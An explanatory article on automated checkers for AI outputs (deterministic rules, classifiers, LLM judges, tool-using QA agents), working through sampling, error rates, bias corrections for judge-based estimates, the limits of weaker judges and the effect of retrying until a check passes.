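# Automated checkers for AI outputs, and how far they can be relied on

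## Why people cannot read every output, and what checks it instead

An automated checker is software that passes, rejects, scores or flags an AI system's outputs without a person reading them. Banks, shops, software firms and AI developers use them to check outputs such as customer-service replies, summaries, code changes and the individual actions of AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in several steps using tools such as a database or a payment service. Some checkers are a few lines of fixed rules, and others are language models instructed to grade the outputs of other language models. All of them make mistakes, and the number and kind of mistakes determine how much an organisation can safely leave unread.

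Automated checkers are used mostly because AI systems produce more outputs than people can read. Suppose a company's AI system produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, and 0.5% of them are bad, meaning that a competent reviewer with all the facts would reject them. If each output takes three minutes to read, reading a day's outputs takes 50,000 hours, or 6,250 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer would read 160 outputs per shift and find, on average, fewer than one bad one.

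The volume is invented but plausible. T-Mobile's AI systems handle more than 200,000 customer conversations a day, according to *‘There Were a Lot of Naysayers’* (Shibu, 2026). Reading them all, at three minutes each, would take 1,250 people working full time.

Long before AI wrote the replies, contact centres had more conversations than they could review, so they checked only a sample. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that manual quality checks typically cover under 5% of calls. Google Cloud says the figure is often under 1%, though it sells an automated alternative and so has a reason to quote a low number. Software firms used to come much closer to full human review, but at a company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), automated review came to cover more work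 than human review within months of a drive to double output with AI.

Besides the expense, people may not keep pace with the speed and complexity of a live system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) includes scaling human monitoring alongside rapid rollouts in its list of barriers. The list draws on three workshops on monitoring that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025 and on its review of 87 papers. It records what practitioners and researchers reported, and nobody measured how large each barrier is. Still, the concern is plausible, because a customer in a chat window will not wait for a reviewer to work through the queue.

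### What a random sample can and cannot do

The company can still read a random sample of its outputs. Reading 1% of a day's outputs, or 10,000, takes 500 hours, which is a day's work for about 63 people. These reviewers should find around 50 of the day's 5,000 bad outputs.

Reading a random sample works very well for estimating the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are bad. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p estimated from n random draws is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 0.5% and n at 10,000, the margin is about 0.14 percentage points, so after one day the company can place its base rate between roughly 0.36% and 0.64%. The margin depends on the number of outputs read and hardly at all on the number produced, so reading 10,000 outputs would give an almost equally precise estimate for a system that produces a hundred million a day. If a software update doubled the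 error rate overnight, the next sample would contain about 100 bad outputs instead of 50, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance.

Sampling does not stop the bad outputs it misses, so about 4,950 of the 5,000 still go out to customers. Reading more helps only in proportion. A 10% sample takes 5,000 hours a day to read and still lets about 4,500 through. A sample can also miss rare failures entirely. If one output in 100,000 discloses another customer's address, that happens ten times a day, but on about nine days in ten a random sample of 10,000 will not contain a single case.

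A clean sample therefore needs careful interpretation, for which statisticians use the rule of three. Suppose reviewers read n random outputs and find nothing wrong. If the true share of bad outputs is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

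If reviewers at the invented company read 300 outputs and find none bad, the rule still gives an upper bound of 1%, or 10,000 bad outputs a day, which is twice the true number. Finding none would not be unusual, because with a true rate of 0.5%, about 22% of random samples of 300 contain no bad outputs. If the reviewers read 10,000 and found none bad, the bound would fall to 0.03%, or 300 bad outputs a day. To support a claim that fewer than one output in 100,000 is bad, they would have to read 300,000 without finding one, which would take 15,000 hours. These figures hold only if the samples are random and the reviewers recognise a bad output when they read it.

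### The substitutes

A company can estimate its error rate by sampling, but this leaves nearly all the errors in place. To act on individual outputs, it needs to check every one, and several tools can do this.

The oldest kind of automated checker is the **deterministic check**, a fixed rule or test that passes or fails an output, or a log of what the AI system did, and always gives the same verdict on the same input. It can check whether a reply contains an order number with the right number of digits, whether code passes its tests, or whether an agent called the identity check before the payment service. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, describes such checks as fast, cheap and easy to debug, but says they reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. On one benchmark, a rule that expected 96.124991… marked 96.12 as wrong.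 A rule can just as easily pass a bad answer, because it accepts anything that meets its literal terms.

A **trained classifier** uses a pattern learned from examples instead of a written rule. People label some thousands of messages as, say, "contains a complaint" or "does not", and training adjusts a statistical model until its answers match the labels as closely as it can. The classifier then gives each new text a category or a score between 0 and 1, and the company chooses the score above which a text is flagged. Classifiers suit narrow questions that come up constantly and can't be reduced to a list of forbidden words. Gradient Labs' *The Largest-Known AI Agent Deployment In Banking* (2026), a vendor's promotional account, describes this kind of screening at a European bank with around 10 million users. Software checks every support conversation before and after the AI agent replies,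 looking for complaints, sensitive information and financial advice, among other things. Either a classifier or a prompted language model can do that job. The classifier is usually cheaper to run, but it tends to be unreliable on texts unlike its labelled examples.

An **LLM judge** is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, with instructions to score or classify another system's output. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict. The context may include the customer's question, a reference answer, a policy document or a list of criteria. The verdict depends only on x, C and what the model learned in training.

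A judge's verdict can take several forms. A single score ("rate this reply from 1 to 10") is easy to collect but hard to interpret, since a rude but correct reply and a charming but false one can both get a 6 and need different fixes. A rubric breaks the question into written criteria, each with its own answer. Anthropic recommends giving each criterion to a separate judge and letting judges decline to decide, for example by answering "Unknown" when they lack the information. In a pairwise choice, the judge picks the better of two outputs. This helps a developer choose between two versions of a system, but it is of little use for deciding whether to send a particular reply, because the better of the two may still be bad. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes the same formats for what it calls meta-judges, which are models that grade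 the verdicts of other judges. A meta-judge may give an overall score, apply a short or long rubric, answer true or false, or compare two verdicts.

Judges have spread quickly because they handle free text that no rule could cover. But they cost more than rules, and the same judge can return different verdicts on the same output in different runs. A more basic limit follows from the formula. If a reply says that a parcel arrived on Tuesday and the delivery record is not in C, the judge cannot determine whether the parcel arrived then by reasoning about the text.

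A **QA agent** (QA for quality assurance) is an attempt to get round that limit. It is a checker built on a language model that takes several steps and uses tools before giving a verdict. It starts from the output and chooses an action, such as querying a database or running code. It then uses the result, along with what it already has, to choose the next action or to stop. You et al. name two sorts of evidence that it can fetch and a fixed-context judge cannot. The first is the state of the world outside the text, such as files, database records and the live content of a web page. The second is published fact that the model does not reliably hold, such as current prescribing information for a drug.

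Toloka's *LLM QA* describes a commercial checker that the data-labelling company runs on work its annotators submit. The software launches a separate agent for each quality criterion. Each agent can download web pages, view images and run scripts, and returns "Pass", "Fail" or "Unable to verify". Toloka considers the third verdict the most important part of the design, arguing that a model with no way to express uncertainty will make up an answer. Broken links and ambiguous guidelines can both trigger this verdict.

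*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges that had tools with judges that had only the text, using 516 records of AI agents at work on searches, databases and office software. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. A perfect score is 1. Tools added 0.13 on average, but the average with tools was still only 0.72. For budget reasons, the tool-using judges ran on just two models, a small version of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so stronger models may well do better now. A comparison by You and colleagues of five tool-using judges, on benchmarks made mostly of preference judgments, found uneven gains. The two results are compatible if tools help mainly where there is a fact to look up.

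Unlike the other checks, **aggregate analytics** summarise many events, such as complaints, reversed refunds or abandoned conversations, instead of judging individual outputs. They can take the form of a weekly complaint rate, a control chart that signals when a rate leaves its normal range, or an A/B test that compares two versions of a system on live customers. Their great advantage is that they record what happened to real people. However, Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring detects a problem only after it has reached users, that A/B tests take days or weeks, and that feedback comes from self-selected users and skews towards severe cases.

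### One refund reply, from draft to dispatch

Companies usually chain several of these checkers together, with the cheapest first. A refund is a good example because money moves and AI systems now do this work. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business is adding it to its customer-service product. The pipeline below is invented, though several of its checks follow a worked example in Anthropic's guide.

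A customer writes to a shop that her coffee grinder arrived last week with a cracked lid, and asks for a refund. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and a person must approve any refund above $100. The AI system drafts a reply that apologises, confirms that the order qualifies, and promises $84 to her card within five working days. The shop sends the reply and issues the refund only after the draft passes the checks.

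The rules run first. The draft passes because the order number has the right format, the amount is under $100, the log shows an identity check, and the reply includes the required sentence about timing. A draft that promised $84 for a $48 grinder would also pass, since the rule compares the amount with the cap and not with the price. The company could and probably should add a rule for that error, but it will do so only once somebody has thought of it.

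Next, a classifier scores the exchange for other customers' personal data and for threats of legal action. The score is 0.04, below the threshold of 0.5, so the draft moves on. This kind of classifier responds to wording, so it would not catch a false delivery date, which is worded the same way as a true one. It may also miss a threat phrased in a way its training examples did not include.

The judge receives the conversation, the draft, the shop's refund policy and a rubric with three criteria: the reply responds to the customer's frustration, it explains clearly what will happen, and the policy supports everything the reply says about it. The judge returns yes for all three. The customer wrote "last week", the policy allows 30 days, and the draft is consistent with both. Any false statement that appears in both the customer's message and the draft will pass this step, because the judge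 has nothing to compare it with.

The QA agent queries the order database and finds that the order exists, belongs to this customer and cost $84. It then tries twice to get the delivery date from the delivery company's system, but gets an error message each time, so it returns "unable to verify" for the 30-day condition. This step is the most likely to catch a factual error, but it can also fail. If the customer had bought two grinders, the agent might look up the newer order and pass the reply based on the wrong record. The database might be out of date. Or, instead of returning "unable to verify", the agent might treat the customer's "last week" as confirmation of the delivery date.

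"Unable to verify" triggers escalation, which hands the output to a person or to a stronger checker. A reviewer opens the case, sees what is unresolved, and finds the delivery record by another route. It shows that the grinder arrived 41 days ago, so the policy does not allow the refund the draft promised, and she rewrites the draft. Another reviewer, at the end of a long queue, might have noticed three passes and one technical error and clicked "approve". Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept an automated verdict without enough scrutiny.

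A person read the reply partly by luck. If the agent had picked up the wrong parcel, the reply would have passed every automated check and no person would have read it. The company would have learned of the mistake later, if at all, from a statistic such as the monthly total of refunds paid outside the window. This is a reason to keep the random sample alongside the pipeline and to draw part of it from outputs that every checker passed, since reviewers who read only escalated cases learn a lot about the checkers' false alarms but almost nothing about their misses.

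The escalation rate also determines how much time reviewers need. If the invented company's pipeline escalates 1% of outputs, reviewers must check 10,000 cases a day. At three minutes each, that takes 500 hours, the same as the random sample. Three minutes is optimistic for cases that software has already failed to settle. If unclear guidelines lead the agent to mark 5% of outputs "unable to verify", review takes 2,500 hours a day, and the company will be more tempted to make the agent less cautious.

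### Counting the errors

To find out how good a checker is, someone has to compare its verdicts with the ground truth, meaning the verdicts that count as correct for the test. These usually come from experts or from a known answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts label 1,000 outputs and find 100 of them bad, and that the company then runs a checker on the same 1,000.

| | Ground truth: bad | Ground truth: good | Total |
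|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 80 (caught) | 45 (false alarms) | 125 |
| Checker passes | 20 (missed) | 855 (rightly passed) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Nearly everything that researchers report about checkers is a ratio between cells of such a table.

- The **detection rate** is the share of bad outputs that the checker flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Many papers call it sensitivity or recall.
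- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all outputs that are bad: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact bad: 80 of 125, or 64%.

Detection rate and precision are easy to confuse, and vendors do not always make the difference clear. Precision affects the reviewer, who here spends time on false alarms for about one flag in three. Misses affect the customers, and they make up 20 of the 875 outputs that went through, or 2.3%. Precision also depends on the base rate, so where bad outputs are rarer, a much larger share of the same checker's flags are false alarms.

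Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5% in the table, only 3.5 points above what a checker would score by passing everything. At the company with a million outputs a day, where only 0.5% are bad, a checker that passed everything would be 99.5% accurate without catching a single bad output.

A company can usually trade one kind of error for the other. Lowering a classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 will catch more bad outputs and flag more good ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with taking three minutes of a reviewer's time. Toloka openly accepts extra flags because it regards a false pass as the worse mistake. On its own test of more than 300 submissions, its agent's "Fail" verdicts had a precision of 75.6% and a recall of 79.5%. About a quarter of those verdicts were given to work that Toloka's senior reviewers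 considered acceptable, and about a fifth of the work they considered bad did not get a "Fail". Toloka loaded the test with ambiguous and borderline cases, so the agent should do better on ordinary submissions. However, Toloka sells the agent, and it also designed the test and supplied the ground truth.

The table should also include the third verdict, "unable to verify". If every output with that verdict goes to a person, it makes sense to count it as a flag, which gives a cautious agent a higher detection rate but more false alarms. If the company leaves those cases out of the count, the agent's figures improve even though its checking hasn't, because the test no longer includes the hardest outputs.

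The labels used to test a checker can also be unreliable. For some of the search tasks in AJ-Bench, Shi and colleagues took the majority vote of six language models as the correct label, so a judge gets credit on those tasks for agreeing with other models. For the office-software tasks, the labels came from scripts that compare the finished file with a reference file, and the researchers checked every record by hand because such scripts can make mistakes. Reliable labels are even harder to get after deployment. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that correct labels for live outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. In the refund case, the right verdict depended on a delivery record that took a person some effort to find.

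Human labels also contain errors, and a larger sample does not remove them. If the reviewers who read the company's 10,000 random outputs recognise only four in five of the bad ones, they find about 40 instead of 50 and estimate the base rate at 0.4%. After one day, the true figure of 0.5% is still barely within the margin of error. After thirty days and 300,000 readings, the margin has shrunk to about 0.02 points, so the company is very confident in an estimate that is too low.

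## What probability theory says about an imperfect checker

Suppose the company with a million outputs a day runs a checker on every one, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Of the day's 5,000 bad outputs, the checker catches 4,500 and misses 500. It also flags 2% of the 995,000 good outputs, which adds 19,900 false alarms. Reviewers therefore get 24,400 flags a day, and only about 18% of them are correct, a figure known as the checker's precision. At three minutes each, the flags take 1,220 hours to read, or a full eight-hour shift for about 153 people.

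The checker is still worth using. Reading a 1% random sample took 500 hours and found about 50 bad outputs, while reading the outputs the checker flags takes about two and a half times as long and finds 4,500. But more than four in five flags are false, and reviewers who see mostly false flags all day may start to dismiss the real ones.

### Why most of the flags are false

Write p for the base rate, Se for the detection rate (sensitivity) and Sp for one minus the false-alarm rate (specificity). Bayes' rule then gives

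precision = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)).

The rule is easier to follow in odds. Before the check, the odds that an output is bad are 1 to 199. A flag multiplies them by Se/(1 − Sp), here 45, which makes them 45 to 199. A factor of 45 is strong evidence, but bad outputs are so rare to begin with that a flagged output is still more likely to be good than bad. A pass divides the odds by Sp/(1 − Se), here 9.8.

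The same checker performs very differently at other base rates:

| Base rate | Bad outputs caught | Bad outputs missed | False alarms | Precision | Hours to read the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 450 | 50 | 19,990 | 2.2% | 1,022 |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 500 | 19,900 | 18% | 1,220 |
| 5% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 19,000 | 70% | 3,200 |
| 20% | 180,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 92% | 9,800 |

If engineers eliminate nine in ten errors, the base rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, but reviewers' reading time falls only from 1,220 hours to 1,022. They then go through about 45 flags to find one bad output. The table probably overstates the checker's performance here, because it keeps the detection rate at 90%, and errors that survive a round of fixes are likely to be harder to catch.

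Precision measured on a test set doesn't carry over to live outputs either. On a test set where 10% of outputs are bad, this checker's precision would be 83%. A buyer who expected the same precision on live outputs would hire far too few reviewers.

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching more errors does. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 18% to 20%. Halving the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% increases precision to 31% and cuts the time needed to read the flagged outputs to about 720 hours. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45%.

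### Correcting a reported failure rate

The company's managers may want a single number for how often the AI system fails, and the checker seems to supply one, since it flags 2.44% of outputs. That is nearly five times the true rate. The flagged share q combines bad outputs that the checker caught with good outputs that it wrongly flagged:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p.

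Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With q at 0.0244, Sp at 0.98 and Se at 0.90, the formula gives 0.0044/0.88, or 0.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges and worked out when the raw score is too high or too low. The flagged share overstates the base rate when the base rate is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), and understates it when the base rate is above that. For this checker, the crossover is at 16.7%. At a base rate of 20%, for example, it flags 19.6% of outputs.

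An uncorrected score also understates differences between systems. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If a model improves from 50% correct to 60%, its uncorrected score rises only from 60% to 66%.

The correction is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the company assumes a rate of 1.5% when it is really 2%, the formula gives 1.06%, about double the true base rate. If it assumes 2.5%, the formula gives −0.07%. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the estimate turns negative whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false-alarm rate. An error in the detection rate matters much less at this base rate. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only to 0.56%.

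So the company needs to know Sp to within a small fraction of a percentage point, and for that it needs human labels. Suppose reviewers label m₁ bad outputs and m₀ good ones, and the company estimates Se and Sp from how the checker treated them. The variance of the corrected estimate is then approximately

[q(1 − q)/N + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where N is the number of outputs the checker scored. If the labels come from a random sample of 10,000, with about 9,950 good outputs and 50 bad, the 95% margin of error is about 0.32 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the term for Sp.

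That margin is more than twice the 0.14 points the company would get by ignoring the checker and counting the bad outputs among the same 10,000. Lee and colleagues derived the general condition under which the corrected judge gives a smaller variance than human labels alone. When Se equals Sp and half the outputs are bad, the most favourable base rate, Se and Sp must both exceed about 85%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and human labels alone gave a smaller variance than any of the seven. On AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

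The correction is more useful when the labels are old. Lee and colleagues assume that the checker flags a fixed share of bad outputs and another fixed share of good ones, even as the mix of good and bad changes. Under that assumption, a company could label 10,000 outputs in March and use the resulting Se and Sp all year, even if the base rate doubled in June. In their simulations, the corrected estimate stayed unbiased when the labelled set and the new data had different base rates, but the rival estimators became biased.

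The two rates may not stay constant from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the assumption that they do judge invariance, and anyone who measures a judge on one model's outputs and reuses the result for another's relies on it. A new model may write more fluently, which makes its errors harder to spot, or in a style that leads the judge to flag good outputs more often. The same paper warns that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small. At zero, the checker flags good and bad outputs at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information.

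The error rates used to correct a checker's totals can come from very few labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to classify 65,704 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews as similar or not, then corrected the totals. It measured the model's specificity on 94 labelled pairs, of which the model classified 91 correctly. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If the model had classified 5% of pairs as similar, the true share could have been anything from zero to about 4.6%. The paper's intervals include this uncertainty. The correction also requires assuming that error rates measured on pairs involving AI reviews hold for pairs of human reviews, which the paper describes as plausible but untested.

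In repeated trials on Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues' nominal 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. But the intervals spanned 18 to 27 percentage points on average, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

The correction is of little use when a checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges on AI agents that carry out transactions in conversation, describes a batch for which the judge reported a 0% failure rate. It concludes that nobody can bound the true rate from such a result without independent human labels. That is slightly too strong mathematically, because a known detection rate does give a bound. If a checker catches 20% of bad outputs and flags none of n, the rule of three bounds the flagged share at 3/n, and therefore the true failure rate at 15/n. The paper's caution is still sensible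 in practice, because a checker that can't recognise the kind of failure in a batch will flag nothing however common that failure is, and its detection rate on other failures is then irrelevant.

### Letting people label a subsample

A company that can label some of today's outputs has a simpler option than estimating Se and Sp. The checker scores everything, people label a random subsample, and the labels are used to measure how far off the checker is on average. Let c be 1 if the checker flags an output and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if a person finds the output bad and 0 if not. The estimate is

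p̂ = (mean of c over all N outputs) + (mean of y − c over the n labelled outputs).

In the example, the checker flags 2.44% of all outputs. Among 10,000 labelled outputs it should flag about 244, while people find about 50 bad, so the mean difference is −1.94 percentage points. Adding this to 2.44% gives 0.5%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the general method behind this estimate in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It gives valid confidence intervals however accurate or inaccurate the predicting model is, provided people label a random sample of the same outputs.

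Valid intervals can still be wide. The variance of p̂ is Var(c)/N + Var(y − c)/n. With a million outputs the first term is tiny, so almost all of the variance comes from the second. The checker and the reviewers disagree on 2.04% of outputs (19,900 false alarms and 500 misses), which makes Var(y − c) about 0.020, compared with about 0.005 for the human labels alone. With 10,000 labels, the margin of error is 0.28 percentage points with the checker and 0.14 without it, because the false alarms add more noise than the catches remove.

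*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the checker an adjustable weight λ:

p̂ = (mean of y over the labelled outputs) + λ × (mean of c over all outputs − mean of c over the labelled outputs).

If the labelled sample happens to contain more flags than usual, it probably also contains more bad outputs, so the formula lowers the estimate by λ points for each percentage point of excess flags. The best λ here is about 0.18, close to the precision, because each extra flag corresponds to roughly 0.18 extra bad outputs on average. With that weight, the margin with 10,000 labels falls slightly, from 0.138 points to 0.127.

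Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these estimators mathematically and in simulations. They proved that the unweighted version has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that for yes-or-no verdicts the version with the best weight is as precise as any estimator of its kind can be. The figures in the example follow the same order, with 0.32 points for the Rogan–Gladen correction, 0.28 for the unweighted version and 0.127 for the version with the best weight.

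The proof assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being measured. If the labels are from March and the base rate has since doubled to 1%, the checker now flags 2.88% of outputs. The Rogan–Gladen formula correctly gives 1%, as long as Se and Sp have not changed, but the weighted estimate gives only 0.58% because it depends heavily on the March labels. The weighted estimate is therefore the better choice when the labels are a fresh random sample, and the Rogan–Gladen formula is better when they are old.

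*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats the number of human labels a checker saves as a question of study design, much like choosing the number of patients for a clinical trial. The LLM judge rates all N outputs, and each output then has a known probability of going to a person. Kim uses a doubly robust estimator, which stays valid if either the model predicting human ratings or the sampling probabilities are correct. The investigator sets the sampling probabilities, so they are always correct.

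Suppose a study without a judge would need n* human ratings. Let ρ² be the squared correlation between human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge, and let π be the share of outputs that people rate. A design with the judge matches the precision of n* ratings when

N/n* = 1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − ρ²).

As the number of judge ratings N grows, the number of human ratings needed falls towards a floor of n*(1 − ρ²). In Kim's example, where n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, the floor is 60, and an investigator with 2,000 judge ratings needs 65 human ratings. A weak judge saves very few human ratings. When n* is 100 and ρ² is 0.1, doubling the judge ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed only from 95 to 92.

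The company's checker is weak in this sense, despite catching 90% of errors. Its ρ² is about 0.16, so it reduces the labels needed from 10,000 to about 8,400 and saves 80 hours of reading. Overestimating ρ² is also risky, as Kim acknowledges. If a pilot study puts ρ² at 0.7 and an investigator therefore collects 65 ratings, but the true value is 0.4, the result will have the precision of 106 human ratings instead of the planned 200.

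The choice of which outputs people label can matter more than the estimator. Kim shows that having people label fewer outputs where the judge predicts human ratings well reduces the total number of labels needed, but by at most 12.9% in the cases tested. Those calculations assume that human ratings vary equally in every group. In the company's case, they vary much more among flagged outputs, about 18% of which are bad, than among passed ones, of which only 0.05% are bad. If the company draws 3,000 labels from the flagged outputs and 7,000 from the passed ones, and weights each group by its share of all outputs, the margin of error falls to about 0.06 percentage points. Simple random sampling would need some 50,000 labels to achieve the same margin. The margin is approximate because it depends on finding only three or four bad outputs among the 7,000.

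If reviewers read every flag, the company knows the number of catches and only has to estimate the misses. A random sample of 10,000 passed outputs would contain about five of the 500 misses, so the company could only narrow the total number of misses to between roughly 70 and 930.

Evidence from real data is encouraging but limited. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference and a related method, design-based supervised learning, on four datasets of short English or German texts. On average, both methods gave estimates closer to the reference result than estimates from a small number of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its results varied more between datasets.

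### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

The small saving in the example reflects a general limit. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider how to estimate a model's accuracy from n human labels and any number of judge verdicts. They assume that the labels and verdicts are all yes or no, that the labels come from a uniform random sample, and that the estimate must be unbiased whatever the pattern of the judge's errors.

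They proved that, under these assumptions, no estimator can make n labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The weighted estimate above reaches this limit when judge verdicts are unlimited. They also proved that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it assesses. In that case, n labels can be worth at most 2n, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

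The reason can be seen by counting errors. The model's errors consist of those the judge catches and those it misses. The judge's errors consist of its false alarms and the same misses. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, its false alarms must be at least as numerous as its catches, so at most half its flags are right. A little algebra shows that

ρ² = (Se + Sp − 1) × (precision − share of passed outputs that are bad).

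For a judge better than chance, Se + Sp − 1 is at most 1 and the second bracket is at most the precision, so ρ² can't exceed ½.

The company's checker falls under this limit even though it is right on about 98% of outputs, because the AI system it checks is right on 99.5%. Its ρ² is 0.88 × 0.184, or about 0.16, so each label is worth about 1.19. Any checker of a very reliable system will have the same problem unless it raises even fewer false alarms.

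High agreement with human labels does not guarantee that a checker reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose 0.5% of outputs are failures and a checker flags 0.5% of outputs at random. It agrees with the truth on 99% of outputs and gives the correct failure rate, yet it saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that such cases exist at every level of agreement from 50% up to just below 100%. They also showed that a checker with agreement r can score a model up to 1 − r too high or too low. At 85% agreement, its scores are certain to rank two models correctly only if the models' true scores differ by more than 30 percentage points.

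An imperfect judge can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some more. Each model then disagrees with the judge on every extra correct answer, so the best model gets the lowest score. This case is extreme, but the order also changed considerably when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the MMLU test of general knowledge, to judge the ten leading models on that test.

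In the paper's experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies, using a judge hardly ever made a label worth more than two labels without one, and on MMLU the gain was often much smaller. The exception was when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would give different figures. The theorem doesn't depend on the year, because it compares the judge with the model being judged, and newer judges usually evaluate newer models.

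There are several ways around the limit:

- **A more accurate judge.** If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, with ε below 1, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. A judge with a quarter of the model's errors could make each label worth up to eight.
- **An easier task for the judge.** Checking a delivery date against a database is easier than writing a good reply about a refund. A QA agent with access to the records may therefore be more accurate than the system it checks, even if the same language model runs both.
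- **Non-uniform sampling.** The company's split of 3,000 flagged and 7,000 passed outputs made each label worth about five, although its checker is less accurate than its AI system. Dividing the outputs by subject helps much less. When Dorner and colleagues did this with the 57 subjects of MMLU, a weaker judge stayed below the factor of two in every subject.

A similar limit applies when the checker gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, as Dorner and colleagues proved for prediction-powered estimates. In practice, probabilities helped somewhat, raising the factor to slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model about 5% less accurate than itself.

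The theorem is about estimating an average. A checker that saves few labels may still be well worth running to stop bad outputs, as the company's checker does 4,500 times a day.

### Retrying until the checker passes

Many AI systems respond to a failed check by trying again, and send the first output that passes. Suppose the company does this, with the same 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate, and that each attempt is independent of the last. If a share r of attempts is bad, the share of accepted outputs that are bad is

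r(1 − Se) / (r(1 − Se) + (1 − r)Sp).

For ordinary requests, where perhaps 20% of attempts are bad, the share of passed outputs that are bad is 0.020/0.804, or about 2.5%, and the system needs 1.24 attempts on average. For hard requests, where 95% of attempts are bad, the share is 0.095/0.144, or about 66%, and the system needs about seven attempts. The checker is equally good in both cases, but hard requests produce so few good outputs that most of the outputs it passes are bad.

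More attempts don't change the share of passed outputs that are bad, which stays at 66%, but they increase the number of customers who receive one. Out of 1,000 hard requests with a single attempt each, the checker passes 95 bad outputs and 49 good ones, and sends the other 856 requests to a person. With unlimited retries, the requests that most need human review no longer get it. All 1,000 get an automatic reply, and about 660 of the replies are bad.

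When some requests are harder than others, outputs accepted after many attempts are much less trustworthy than those accepted at once. In an example with 900 ordinary requests and 100 hard ones, 3.7% of the outputs that pass at the first attempt are bad. At the fifth attempt the figure is 58%, because nearly all the ordinary requests have already been dealt with. The company should therefore record the number of attempts and escalate a request after two or three failures.

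In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in code. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and ran the solutions that passed its standard tests through a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' solutions failed the larger set more often than stronger models' did. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

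They also calculated how many attempts are worth making if a wrong solution does harm. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. For the company's hard requests, it is zero even if a bad reply does only as much harm as a good one does good, because nearly two in three accepted replies are bad. For the ordinary requests, retrying is worthwhile until a bad reply does about 39 times as much harm as a good one does good.

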